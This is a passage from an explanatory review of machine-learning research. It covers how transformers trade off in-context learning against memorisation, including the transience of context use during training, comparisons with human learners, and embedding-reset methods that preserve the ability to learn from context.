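Small transformers behaved much like this. Their training data had five common classes, which supplied 90% of the examples, and five rare ones. As the researchers increased the amount of data, the networks stopped relying on context sooner for the common classes than for the rare ones. Between those two points, they used both strategies. When the researchers added enough noise to make the items hard to memorise, the networks kept using context. The researchers concluded that how learnable the items are matters more than their distribution itself, which fits Chan and colleagues' surprising result with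 more varied drawings. But the theory leaves out the difficulty of learning h, which was the main obstacle in Reddy's experiments.

### Weighing loss against complexity

Memorising gives the lowest possible error on the training data, yet networks can learn a more general solution instead. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that this happens because networks favour simple solutions until the evidence for a complicated one is strong enough.

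In one of Wurgaft and colleagues' tasks, a network is trained on D urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls. The network receives a run of balls from one urn and predicts the next. A memorising predictor, M, infers which of the D urns the balls probably came from and uses that urn's stored mixture. A generalising predictor, G, allows for any mixture and predicts from the colour counts so far. M is more accurate on the training urns but fails on new ones. Both predictors use the context in this task, like the two circuits that Gibson and colleagues found for sequences of symbols. In another task, adapted from Nguyen and Reddy, M gives stored labels and G copies labels from the context, so the contrast between M and G matches the one between in-weights and in-context learning.

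The researchers treat training as a choice between M and G by Bayes' rule:

log [P(M | data) / P(G | data)] = log [P(data | M) / P(data | G)] + log [P(M) / P(G)]

The first term on the right is the evidence from the data. Let ΔL be G's average loss minus M's, which is how much better M predicts each training sequence. If the learner made full use of N training steps, the evidence would grow in proportion to N × ΔL. But a neural network's loss falls more and more slowly during training, so the researchers assume that the evidence grows as γN^(1−a)ΔL, where γ and a are constants.

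The other term is the preference for simplicity. The researchers set the initial probability of a predictor Q in proportion to 2^(−K(Q)^b), where K(Q) is the length of the shortest computer program that would carry it out and b is a third constant. Nobody can calculate that length exactly, so they compress the code and data for each predictor and use the size of the smallest file. M needs a list of all D urns, so its file grows with D. G needs no list. Putting the terms together gives

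η = γN^(1−a)ΔL − ln 2 × (K(M)^b − K(G)^b)

and the network's prediction should be

σ(η) × M + (1 − σ(η)) × G, where σ(η) = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

Suppose a is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and the complexity term is 10. After 2,500 steps, η = 0.1 × 50 − 10 = −5, so M gets less than 1% of the weight. After 10,000 steps, η is 0 and the two predictors have equal weight. After 22,500 steps, η is 5 and M gets over 99%. If adding urns doubles the complexity term to 20, the two predictors reach equal weight at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. A network trained on many urns may therefore generalise throughout training, while one trained on fewer can generalise at first and memorise later.

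For each task, the researchers fitted the three constants to some of the networks' predictions, then tested the formula on other amounts of training and other values of D. The formula did very well; in the urn task, for example, its average rank correlation with the networks was 0.97. Networks with wider feed-forward blocks memorised more, and the formula fitted them with a smaller b, as if they had a weaker penalty on complexity.

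Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge a crucial limitation: the size of a compressed file is only a rough guide to what is complex for a transformer. Their formula also gives a single answer for each combination of N and D, so it can't explain why Nguyen and Reddy's networks ended up with different strategies after training on the same number of items. Nguyen and Reddy's account explains more about how the competition happens, but only in small networks with one type of task. In both accounts, memorising gets harder as the number of items grows, whether difficulty is measured by training time or file size. This agreement isn't fully independent, because Reddy co-authored both papers.

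### The "+3 steps" task

None of these theories is about people, but Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield adapted the task so that people could do it. On each trial, participants saw a picture in the middle of the screen, surrounded by a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to press a digit from 0 to 9. One picture in the ring matched the one in the middle, and the correct digit was always three steps clockwise from that match. Participants weren't told this rule, but they saw the correct digit after every response. Each picture also kept the same digit throughout training, so participants could either discover the rule or memorise which digit went with each picture.

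In the first experiment, four groups of about 30 people had 150 training trials each, with α set at 0, 1, 2 or 4. At α = 0 every picture was new. At α = 4 one picture came up 139 times, another nine times and a third twice. By the last block of training the groups were about equally accurate, at 86% on average, so their training scores didn't reveal how they were doing it. The tests, which gave no feedback, did:

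| Learners | In-context test | In-weights test |
|---|---|---|
| People, α = 0 | 86% | 7% |
| People, α = 4 | 17% | 97% |
| Transformers, α = 0 | almost 100% | about 10% |
| Transformers, α = 4 | about 10% | almost 100% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Both people and transformers switched between using context and memorising at around α = 1. In a conflict test, the ring paired a trained picture with a new digit. People followed the ring after varied training, but increasingly gave the trained digit as training became more repetitive. The researchers preregistered their predictions and replicated the main results with 120 new people.

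The reversal on the in-weights test is less dramatic than it looks, because the test drew its pictures from the same distribution as the training. At α = 4, a person could get about 92% right by remembering the digit for one picture, whereas at α = 0 they would have needed to remember 150 pictures after seeing each once. The scores therefore reflect what there was to memorise as well as how people went about it. But this doesn't explain the in-context scores, because people trained at α = 4 saw the rule at work on every trial and still didn't learn it.

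Other kinds of network didn't show the human pattern. Feed-forward networks and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, learned the training trials easily, but none learned to use the ring reliably.

### Learning both

Only about 4% of people in the first experiment did well on both tests. The 7% of transformers that scored above chance on both were poor at using context, because they picked one of the seven digits in the ring at random. At α = 1, some transformers had learned to use context and others had memorised, so the two abilities appeared together only in the average across networks. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found the same with networks of up to ten layers. Chan and colleagues had reported both abilities within the same model, though they warned that the best skew might depend on the training set-up. It isn't clear which difference between the studies explains the conflicting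 results.

In the second experiment, the researchers drew half of the pictures from a uniform distribution and half from a skewed one (α = 2), then shuffled them together. With this composite distribution, 31 of 50 transformers (62%) and 17 of 50 people (34%) learned both strategies. On average, people scored 66% on the in-context test and 57% on the in-weights test.

Averages like these could be misleading. If half of the group scored 100% on one test and 10% on the other, and the rest did the opposite, both averages would be 55% although nobody had learned both strategies. The researchers therefore calculated an index for each person:

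D = ((in-context score − 0.1)/0.9) × ((in-weights score − 0.1)/0.9)

A person at chance on either test gets 0, and a person with two perfect scores gets 1. The average was 0.27 after composite training, 0.08 after training at α = 2, and about 0 after uniform training.

The theories of competition suggest why the mixture works. The most common picture should have appeared about 37 times in 120 trials, often enough to memorise. But memory couldn't help with the pictures in about half of the trials, so the learner kept making errors on those until it found the rule. Reddy had similarly trained single networks to both memorise and use context, by mixing ordinary sequences with sequences in which all the items were new and had random labels.

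### What the mouse showed

In their fourth experiment, the researchers tested whether people also find the answer in the same way as a transformer. Forty people did the task in person, half trained at α = 0 and half at α = 2. On the test trials the display was blurred, and participants used the mouse to move a small clear window over it.

On the in-context test, people with varied training usually moved to the matching picture and then to the digit three steps away. They passed through the picture on 85% of trials and the digit on 83%, compared with 43% and 33% for people with repetitive training.

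The transformers used a longer-range induction head, which linked each digit to the picture three positions before it. This head linked all seven pairs in parallel and then searched for the match, while people searched for the match first and then linked only the pair they needed.

The mouse paths are good evidence that people used the ring, but weak evidence that they used anything like an induction head. The rule is to find the picture and count three steps, so almost anyone who follows it with a small window has to move the mouse this way. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield themselves warn against concluding that people and transformers share an algorithm.

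The shared sensitivity to repetition has the same limitation. It is some evidence of how training shapes the choice of strategy, but much weaker evidence of what carries the strategy out. A learner that changes mainly when it makes mistakes, and has two ways to avoid them, will tend to settle on whichever works first. Nguyen and Reddy's equations describe such a learner. So does the account of working memory in which accurate predictions leave little error for the slower process to learn from, though its parts are quite different from those in the equations.

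### When variety comes first

In the third experiment, the order of training affected people and transformers differently. The researchers presented the same half-and-half mixture, but in blocks. One group of people saw two blocks of varied pictures followed by two blocks of repetitive ones, and another group saw the reverse. Those who started with variety did better on the in-context test and followed the ring more often on the conflict test. They did just as well as the other group on the in-weights test, so learning the rule first had not impaired their memory.

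Transformers gained nothing from either order. In the second half of training, they lost the strategy they had learned in the first half while learning the other.

For people, variety first was better than repetition first, but neither of the two groups with alternating blocks differed significantly from any other group on the tests. The result is therefore narrower than a general finding that a curriculum helps. The evidence that variety first helped more people to learn both strategies is also weak. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was 0.97, where 1 would mean no evidence either way.

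Some of the difference between people and transformers may come from the experimental set-up. The people had 120 trials, while the study's networks typically trained on 640,000 sequences, which left far more time for later training to overwrite earlier learning. The people also knew from the instructions that there was a rule and that they would always be right once they discovered it. The transformers had no such hint and no earlier experience of puzzles.

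Still, people kept a rule through 60 trials on which they hardly needed it, and the transformers didn't. Competition over errors also doesn't easily explain why starting with repetition held people back. When the varied pictures arrived, these people could no longer rely on memory and made errors again, so they had as many varied trials on which to discover the rule as the other group. Perhaps they were held back because they had stopped looking at the ring.

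## Why can the use of context fade during training?

In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's third experiment, transformers lost a strategy after the training data changed. A network can also stop using context when the data stay the same and the context still always gives the right answer. Researchers use the term transience for this pattern, in which in-context learning appears during training and disappears as training continues.

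### Training for a hundred times longer

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found this by repeating Chan and colleagues' Omniglot experiment with much longer training. They used a 12-layer transformer, 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each, and only bursty sequences, so the context always contained the answer. Chan and colleagues had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before accuracy on the in-context test had peaked. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the in-weights test slowly rose. The training error kept falling throughout, so a developer who tracked only that error would have missed the decline.

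Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade when some training sequences didn't have the answer in the context, which forced the network to memorise it. The new result was harder to explain because in-context learning faded even though the network never needed to memorise anything.

Deeper networks were no better at keeping the ability. It peaked higher and declined more slowly in wider networks and in networks trained on more characters. Moderately skewed data delayed both the peak and the decline. Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with token embeddings from the LLaMA language models. Whenever in-context learning emerged with these embeddings, it later faded.

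The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the error:

total = error + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

With a suitable λ, in-context learning no longer declined in the time the researchers tested. They inferred that using context takes smaller weights than memorising. This is plausible because one matching procedure can serve every character. But the regularised networks learned little or nothing in their weights, and when λ was above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again. Penalising only the attention weights didn't stop the decline, whereas penalising only the feed-forward blocks or the part that processes images reduced it. This fits the idea that memorising in those parts displaces the use of context.

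### What takes its place

The 2023 paper described the change as a switch from context to memory, but one of its extra tests suggested otherwise, because the networks recalled a character's label better when that label appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong character. Singh and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with a network small enough to analyse part by part, with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. They trained it on the enlarged Omniglot set of 12,800 characters, each with a fixed label. Every training sequence showed two labelled drawings and then a new drawing of one of the two characters.

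This is the network whose conflict test swapped the labels of X and Y, which training had paired with 24 and 25. The researchers ran four tests on it, each ending with a drawing of X:

| Test | Example context | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | X 0, Y 1 | 0 requires the pairing in the context |
| In-weights | A 3, B 7 | 24 requires recall without help |
| Hybrid | A 24, B 7 | 24 requires the stored pairing, but the label is there to copy |
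| Conflict | X 25, Y 24 | 25 follows the context, 24 follows training |

The network first learned to follow the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, it could pass both the in-context and hybrid tests, but on the conflict test it gradually shifted from the context's answer to the trained one. By the end, it chose correctly between the two labels on 98.7% of hybrid trials (chance is 50%). Yet even in a run 16 times as long, its accuracy on the in-weights test was only 0.08% (chance is 0.008%).

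Singh and colleagues call this final strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The network uses a stored pairing to choose between the two labels in the context. It doesn't need to learn more, because one of those two labels is always correct in training.

### One layer changes its job

In both strategies, the second layer finds the right label in the context and copies it. The strategies differ in the information about each label that the first layer passes to the second.

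In the conflict test, the network is given the context "X 25, Y 24" and a drawing of X to label. When it uses in-context learning, its two layers form an induction circuit, in which the first layer marks 25 as "preceded by X" and the second finds that mark and copies 25.

Later in training, the first-layer heads attend from each label to the label itself instead of to the drawing before it. Singh and colleagues think these heads turn 24 into something like a typical X, although they couldn't confirm this directly. The second-layer query from the final drawing now matches 24, wherever it appears, and the second-layer heads copy it.

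Two experiments with checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, support this account. In one, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. Apart from a brief initial phase, the networks behaved almost as before, and those from the middle of training still followed the context. In the other, the researchers combined the embeddings and first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later ones. Using later second layers hardly changed the network's behaviour. The shift from one strategy to the other therefore comes almost entirely from the first layer.

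The researchers also removed the first layer's contribution to different parts of the finished network and repeated the hybrid test:

| What the first layer no longer affects | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 98.7% |
| The output directly | 98.5% |
| Second-layer queries | 95.4% |
| Second-layer values | 59.3% |
| Second-layer keys | 57.5% |

The second layer needs the first to prepare the keys and values, but the first contributes almost nothing to the answer on its own. The hybrid strategy doesn't require two layers, since a one-layer network learned it just as well without ever learning to use context properly. The two-layer network seems to use both layers because its final strategy formed around the connections that in-context learning also uses.

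It is less clear how eight heads store 12,800 pairings. On average the heads all seem to behave alike, putting about 80% of their attention on the right label, but they can differ a lot on individual sequences. Sharpening one head's attention improved its answers when it worked alone but often made the whole network worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that the pairings overlap across the heads, but they describe their evidence as preliminary.

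### How the later strategy helps the earlier one

In-context learning may appear during ordinary training, even though the hybrid strategy eventually replaces it, because that training builds a second layer that in-context learning can also use. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences with randomly assigned labels, so that only in-context learning could succeed, and it got stuck on a long plateau. When they gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run, it learned quickly.

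That second layer had been through a period of in-context learning and might have kept something from that period. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network only on sequences that the hybrid strategy could solve and in-context learning couldn't. They used its second layer in networks that had to learn from context. Second layers taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million sequences into training worked, while earlier and later ones didn't. So for part of training, learning the hybrid strategy builds something that in-context learning can use, even in a network that has never learned from context.

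In-context learning never emerged when the researchers took a network that had fully learned the hybrid strategy and switched it to ordinary bursty data. It emerged, and later faded, only in networks that they switched earlier.

The two strategies don't depend on each other equally. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning couldn't form, but the hybrid strategy developed at about the usual time. To test whether the network simply starts out close to an in-context solution, they switched off the three first-layer heads that had mattered most for in-context learning and retrained from the same starting weights. In-context learning still emerged, slightly later, using other heads.

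Singh and colleagues call this mixture of help and rivalry "strategy coopetition", borrowing a game theory term for competitors who also cooperate. The strategies cooperate in the second layer and compete in the first, because a first-layer head can't give all its attention to both the previous token and the current one.

### A model with four parts

The researchers' mathematical model has four parts. In-context learning needs a, b and c, and the hybrid strategy needs d, b and c. The shared parts b and c stand for the second layer, while a and d stand for the two jobs that the first layer can do. In the paper each part is a list of numbers, but the idea is easier to see if each is a single number with an ideal value of 1. The loss is then

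L = [(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

The square brackets contain the error of in-context learning, plus a small amount μ that it can never remove. The next factor is the error of the hybrid strategy. Because the two are multiplied, doing well at either strategy is enough to make their product small. The last term penalises having both a and d. If μ and α are both 0.1, and b and c are already 1, the loss is:

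| What the network has learned | a | d | Loss | Loss if μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| In-context learning | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid strategy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In-context learning removes most of the loss, but only the hybrid strategy alone removes all of it.

The derivatives show how cooperation arises. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to

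−∂L/∂a = 2bc(1 − abc)(1 − dbc)² − 2αad²

Near the start, when a and d are close to zero, a grows at a rate of about 2bc. This rate is 0.02 if b and c are both 0.1, and 2 if they are both 1, so completing these shared parts makes a grow a hundred times faster. Both strategies work better with larger b and c, so learning either one helps to complete them. This is why a second layer from one strategy could let a stuck network learn the other.

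The rate for d is

−∂L/∂d = 2bc(1 − dbc)[(1 − abc)² + μ] − 2αa²d

In the paper's simulations, d has 160 numbers and a has only 20, so d is slower to learn and in-context learning appears first. At that point a, b and c are 1 and d is still near 0, so the rate for d is 2μ, or 0.2. As d slowly grows, the factor (1 − dbc)² in the rate for a shrinks and the penalty 2αad² rises, until a starts to fall. Eventually a returns to 0 and d reaches 1. If μ is zero, d stops growing once a has reached 1, and in-context learning stays.

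Most simulations with different random starts showed this rise and fall, though in some the parts never developed. In the model, the hybrid strategy also got slightly worse for a moment just as in-context learning was forming. The researchers hadn't been looking for this, but they then found the same brief worsening in the real network's loss. This modestly supports the model, but the model doesn't explain why the hybrid strategy should be better in the long run, because the researchers built that advantage in through μ.

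### Taking away the advantage

The 2023 paper suggested that the advantage arises because attention can't match perfectly, as the softmax always leaves some attention on the wrong items. This can't fully explain the advantage in the two-layer network, where the hybrid strategy also relies on attention.

The 2025 paper proposed instead that the use of context fades because it is harder than the hybrid strategy. To use the context, the network has to match two different drawings of the same character, whereas the hybrid strategy matches a drawing to a label, which never varies. Singh and colleagues removed this difficulty by making the relevant drawing in the context identical to the one the network had to label. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training data, so storing the pairings was as hard as before.

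With identical drawings, the network kept following the context throughout training, and its score on the conflict test approached 1. The researchers then tried identical drawings in the 12-layer network from 2023, with feed-forward blocks and eight labelled drawings per sequence. The use of context showed no sign of declining there either. This second result is weaker evidence, because in-context learning hadn't completely faded in the comparison run.

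The result may help explain why language models can still use context well after very long training. When a word recurs in a text, its token usually has the same embedding each time, similar to the experiment with identical drawings. But much of their use of context requires looser matches, such as recognising that two differently worded reviews are both positive.

The rest of the set-up is less like language, because every question had one permanent answer and the context always contained it. The results also depended on details of the network and the data. In the two-layer network, in-context learning emerged only with one way of representing positions, and not at all when there were 1,600 characters with five drawings each. When the researchers added feed-forward blocks and used 12,800 characters with five drawings each, in-context learning disappeared and then came back. They therefore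 drew no conclusions about the eventual outcome of training small networks with feed-forward blocks.

### Fading without rival circuits

Transience, the fading of context use during training, may not always require two circuits. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute it to training increasingly favoring accuracy over simplicity. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* describes four competing algorithms. More training or a different context length can change which one dominates.

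Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and do not rely on competition. In their task, the context gives examples of a straight-line relationship, and the learner must apply it to a new number. Suppose all the training examples have a slope of either 1 or 3, and the context suggests a slope of 2.6. A learner that generalises uses a slope close to 2.6, while one that has memorised the training slopes uses something close to 3.

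Turnbull and Simon studied kernel regression, a method that combines a fixed set of features and can't develop new circuits. It needs more data to learn complicated patterns than simple ones. With very little data, it learned only the average of the training relationships. With more, it came close to the general solution, and their theory predicts that with still more it moves towards the memorised relationships. They conclude that the general solution is roughly an unfinished version of the memorised one. Their calculations extend to a trillion training examples, but the experiments that checked them stopped at 50,000. They also applied the theory to transformers. Removing the more complicated statistical patterns among the training relationships, without changing the number of relationships, substantially delayed memorising.

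This is a good reason not to infer competition between circuits from a rise and fall in accuracy alone, but it is less convincing as an account of the character task. In that task, a network could learn the hybrid strategy with in-context learning blocked, and a one-layer network learned it without ever using context properly, so in-context learning was not a necessary stage. Memorising also means something different in the two tasks, because Turnbull and Simon's memorising learner still has to use the context to decide which stored relationship applies.

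### Do large language models lose it too?

In 2023, Singh and colleagues warned that very long training might gradually weaken the use of context, but they didn't test large language models. Three later studies examined models saved at intervals during pretraining, the long initial training on text, and found no steady decline.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, followed seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and accuracy at learning tasks from ten examples began to rise at about the same time. Accuracy kept rising until the end of training, although the induction heads' tendency to copy levelled off or fell slightly. By then, many induction heads had turned into function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples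 demonstrate. Switching off function vector heads reduced accuracy far more than switching off ordinary induction heads, especially in larger models. As in the two-layer network, later mechanisms reused earlier ones, but in the Pythia models the change came with better use of context.

Accuracy on ordinary tasks is a poor way to tell whether a model is using context or memory. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, avoided this problem with invented words whose endings changed in every prompt. In one prompt, the endings were "or" for big, "il" for small, "um" for one and "nak" for many. The prompt included the example "zud-or-um" for one big "zud", and the model had to give the word for many big "wugs". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but a model that copies the nearest example would choose "wug-or-um".

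In OLMo-2-7B, the nearest example at first influenced the answer more than the word "many" did. This reversed between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training. Accuracy didn't pass chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model needed about 3.6 trillion to write the answer without being given options. So its use of context was still improving very late in training. OLMo-2-13B, by contrast, briefly went back to relying more on the nearest example, and most of the 16 model series never reached the accuracy criterion. Since the words were new, these tests measure how well models combine information in the context, but not whether they would use that information over something they had memorised.

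Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models use context or stored knowledge. They gave OLMo3 and Apertus models examples with the labels reversed, such as a positive film review marked negative, and asked them to label another example. Models repeatedly switched between following the examples and giving the usual label. Larger models followed the examples more often, while on one set of film reviews the small models consistently gave the usual labels.

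The swings could be very large. In a related test, the answers to a series of sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to work out the next sum rather than continue the sequence. OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on standard tests stayed stable, and averaging five neighbouring checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues think that a model with limited capacity has to divide it between general and shallow methods, and that recent training data determine which prevail. In a small follow-up, choosing the data deliberately could make the model settle on either kind. This pattern differs from a single slow rise and fall, and a temporary drop could easily look like a permanent loss if only two checkpoints were compared.

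The closest parallel to transience comes from instruction finetuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that models' reliance on context first rose and then fell during this training, especially when the context contradicted their stored knowledge. Scores on standard benchmarks kept rising even as this reliance fell, so the loss was easy to miss. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found that finetuned models could become worse at extracting information from a user's text. But the models in both studies had moved from general text to a new kind of training data, whereas Singh and colleagues' networks lost the use of context without such a change.

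## Can one network be trained to keep both strategies?

Changing the training data can help a network keep using context. Including identical drawings in the context stopped this ability from fading, and training on a mixture of varied and repetitive pictures let some networks learn both strategies. But language model developers can't easily control how often each word recurs. Anand and colleagues changed the training procedure instead, repeatedly erasing part of what the network had memorised. They also used a stricter test of whether a network can learn from context.

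### When the word itself carries no information

A reader who sees the sentence "The gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective without having seen either word before. A language model can have trouble with a new word if the word is a single token in its vocabulary. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, and some tokens, which researchers call undertrained tokens, hardly ever occur in the training text. If "gluck" is one of these and a user asks the model to repeat it, the reply may be bizarre, even though repeating a word doesn't require knowing what it means.

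Anand and colleagues test for this weakness by replacing one or more embeddings with random numbers:

embedding of "gluck" → random embedding

A network shows structural in-context learning if it can complete the task even when an item's stored representation, or embedding, carries no information. Success with the original embeddings shows only conditional in-context learning, which may depend on what those embeddings contain, so a network can have the conditional ability without the structural one.

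Most of the earlier experiments tested only the conditional kind. When a network is given a new Omniglot character, for example, its image-processing part has already learned to represent characters in general, so its representation of the new character isn't random.

### Early success, then chance

Anand and colleagues studied how the structural ability develops using the MultiBERTs, a set of language models that learn by filling in missing words and have checkpoints from throughout their training. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell nouns from adjectives using the model's internal activations. They then tested the probe on short sentences such as "The dog is happy".

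When the researchers replaced the noun and the adjective with random embeddings, the probe's accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. With real words in the wrong places, as in "The happy is dog", the probe increasingly classified each word by its usual role rather than its position. The researchers also compared the embeddings with the seventh layer, which adds information from the rest of the sentence. The seventh layer's advantage shrank during training, sooner for common words than for rare ones.

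The probe was trained on ordinary words, so random embeddings might have caused errors in the probe rather than in the model. A second experiment avoids this problem by testing the answers of Pythia-1.4B, a model that generates text. The prompt was a syllogism of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and an answer counted as correct if the model gave C a higher probability than B. With ordinary letters, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With an unseen token in place of A, accuracy rose early in training and then fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

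A score below chance means that the model tended to choose B, the word that followed "All A are" in the first premise. An induction head could produce this error by copying. The model may therefore still be able to copy from context with unfamiliar tokens, and have lost only the ability to combine premises.

### An artificial language of 10,000 words

The researchers then built a task that let them control how common each word was. The network received a three-word sentence and one of its words, and had to produce a pattern that depended on whether that word was the noun or the adjective. For the sentence "dog is happy", the correct output was "happy dog dog" if the word was "dog" and "happy happy happy" if it was "happy". The sentence could also be "is happy dog", so the network couldn't identify the noun by position alone, but it could use the fact that an adjective always followed "is".

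The vocabulary had 10,000 words, and 10% of them could be either a noun or an adjective. A network that memorised every word's role would have to guess on these and get about half of them wrong, so it could score at most 95%. This gave networks a small incentive to use context, and without any ambiguous words they developed no in-context strategy. When half of the words were ambiguous, the networks used context even for the unambiguous ones.

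In ordinary training, accuracy on random embeddings rose and then fell to zero at every level of skew, even when half of the words were ambiguous. The networks mostly kept some conditional in-context learning, but at the highest skew, α = 1.5, they lost that too and failed on rare words as well as random ones. Their overall accuracy was still nearly perfect because rare words barely affect the average. At that skew, the most common tenth of the words fills about 98% of the positions and the rarest tenth fills less than 0.1%.

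The structural ability presumably disappears because the later layers come to depend on finding a word's role in its embedding. During ordinary training, nouns and adjectives formed separate clusters, far from where random embeddings fall. A simple classifier became able to tell the two clusters apart at about the time that accuracy on random embeddings collapsed.

### Resetting the embeddings

The remedy came from work on adapting models to new languages. In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023) wanted to give an English model new embeddings for another language and leave its other weights unchanged. To prepare the model for this, they replaced its embeddings with random numbers every 1,000 training steps and trained the rest of the network as usual. At each replacement, they also reset the embeddings' learning-rate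 schedule and the optimiser's running statistics for them. The error jumped after each reset and then fell again.

With only 5 million tokens of text in each new language, this raised average accuracy on a test of logical inference from 53.3% to 62.7%. Accuracy in English fell from 86.1% to 85.1%.

Anand and colleagues used the same procedure for a different purpose. After a reset, the embedding of "dog" no longer says that it is a noun, so the network has to work this out from the sentence. The embeddings start to store word roles again, but the next reset erases them, whereas the attention and feed-forward weights keep what they have learned about sentences. The procedure has two settings, k and N:

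1. Update all the weights as usual.
2. If the step number is a multiple of k and no greater than N, replace every embedding with random numbers.
3. Go on to the next step.

In active forgetting, N is the whole length of training. With k at 1,000, the networks became nearly perfect on random embeddings at every skew, although at α = 1.5 they took almost 60,000 steps to favour context for common words. But they no longer relied on memory for any words. Resetting the embeddings also stops the network from using knowledge stored elsewhere, since a feed-forward block that had learned to recognise ◊ would no longer receive the same numbers for it.

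Temporary forgetting stops the resets partway through training. In a version of Chan and colleagues' labelling task with token embeddings instead of images, resets occurred every 1,000 steps (k) until step 8,000 (N), for a total of eight, and then ordinary training resumed. The network kept its structural ability and recovered about 90% of the usual in-weights learning for common tokens. In the artificial language, the networks were nearly perfect on both random embeddings and rare words, and for skews of 1 or more they could also rely on memory for common words. A larger N made them rely more on context, while a small N only sometimes preserved the structural ability. The researchers had to search for good values of k and N for each distribution.

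The ability did not fade again once the resets stopped. One apparent reason is that the embeddings of rare words still looked much like random ones, although those of common words had separated into nouns and adjectives. An unseen token was therefore not so different from words that the network handled all the time. It may also have helped that the network could already solve the task from context when the resets stopped, which left little error to drive memorising.

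Networks trained with these methods are still sensitive to the numbers in an embedding. They handled random embeddings drawn from the distribution used for the resets, only partly handled those drawn from a normal distribution with a much larger mean and spread, and failed on those drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Both methods have to be in place from the start of training. Probabilistic temporary forgetting is a version for a model that has already been trained. At each finetuning step, the researchers:

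1. replaced about 10% of the tokens in the text with random embeddings,
2. updated the model's weights,
3. restored all the embeddings to their original values.

They finetuned GPT-2 large with the random embeddings for 2,000 steps on sentences from Wikipedia. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 2% to 92.7%, while accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed, from 93.3% to 92.3%. Finetuning on the same text without the random embeddings left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance.

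This is a large gain with almost no downside, but the evidence is narrow. The original 2% means that GPT-2 nearly always answered B, the word it could copy from the first premise, so finetuning may mainly have corrected that one error. The unseen token was also never the answer, and the model only had to choose between two familiar letters. Restoring the embeddings preserves the information already in them, but it also prevents them from storing anything from the new text.

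### Why smaller weights didn't help

L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, kept Singh and colleagues' networks using context for as long as they tested. Anand and colleagues found that it didn't preserve the structural ability, even when they made the penalty ten times as strong. One likely reason is that an embedding doesn't have to be large to store a word's role. The penalty discourages memorising, but it doesn't train the later layers to handle embeddings that carry no information.

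A penalty can also make unseen tokens harder to tell apart, as Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, showed. Many language models use the same list of numbers to read a token and to produce it. If two tokens never occur in training, the network learns to produce neither, which pushes their lists in similar directions, while the penalty shrinks both. For ordinary gradient descent, Lazić and colleagues proved that each step multiplies the distance between the two lists by at most

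1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty, r is the largest possible size of the network's final activations, and p is the highest probability that the network gives to either token on any training example. Once the network has learned not to produce the tokens, p is close to zero. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.001, the distance then shrinks by at least 0.01% per step, and less than 1% of it remains after 50,000 steps. With the optimiser that most developers use, the researchers saw the lists become similar even without a penalty, though a stronger penalty made the effect stronger.

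This can't be the whole explanation for Anand and colleagues' result, because they drew new random embeddings for their test, which would have differed from one another. It matters more for the real undertrained tokens in a model's vocabulary. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that the developers deliberately left unused. In the smallest model, the average similarity between these tokens' embeddings was 0.78, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, it was 0.24 compared with 0.01. When Lazić and colleagues finetuned the smallest model on logic problems, it took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy with the unused tokens as symbols, but fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

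A separate test of temporary forgetting in the same paper gave less encouraging results. Lazić and colleagues trained small transformers to write out each step of their reasoning on problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" They then replaced the symbols with tokens that were in the vocabulary but had not appeared in the training problems. With resets every 100 steps for the first 10,000 steps, a standard transformer could solve these new problems while the resets continued, but its performance collapsed once they stopped.

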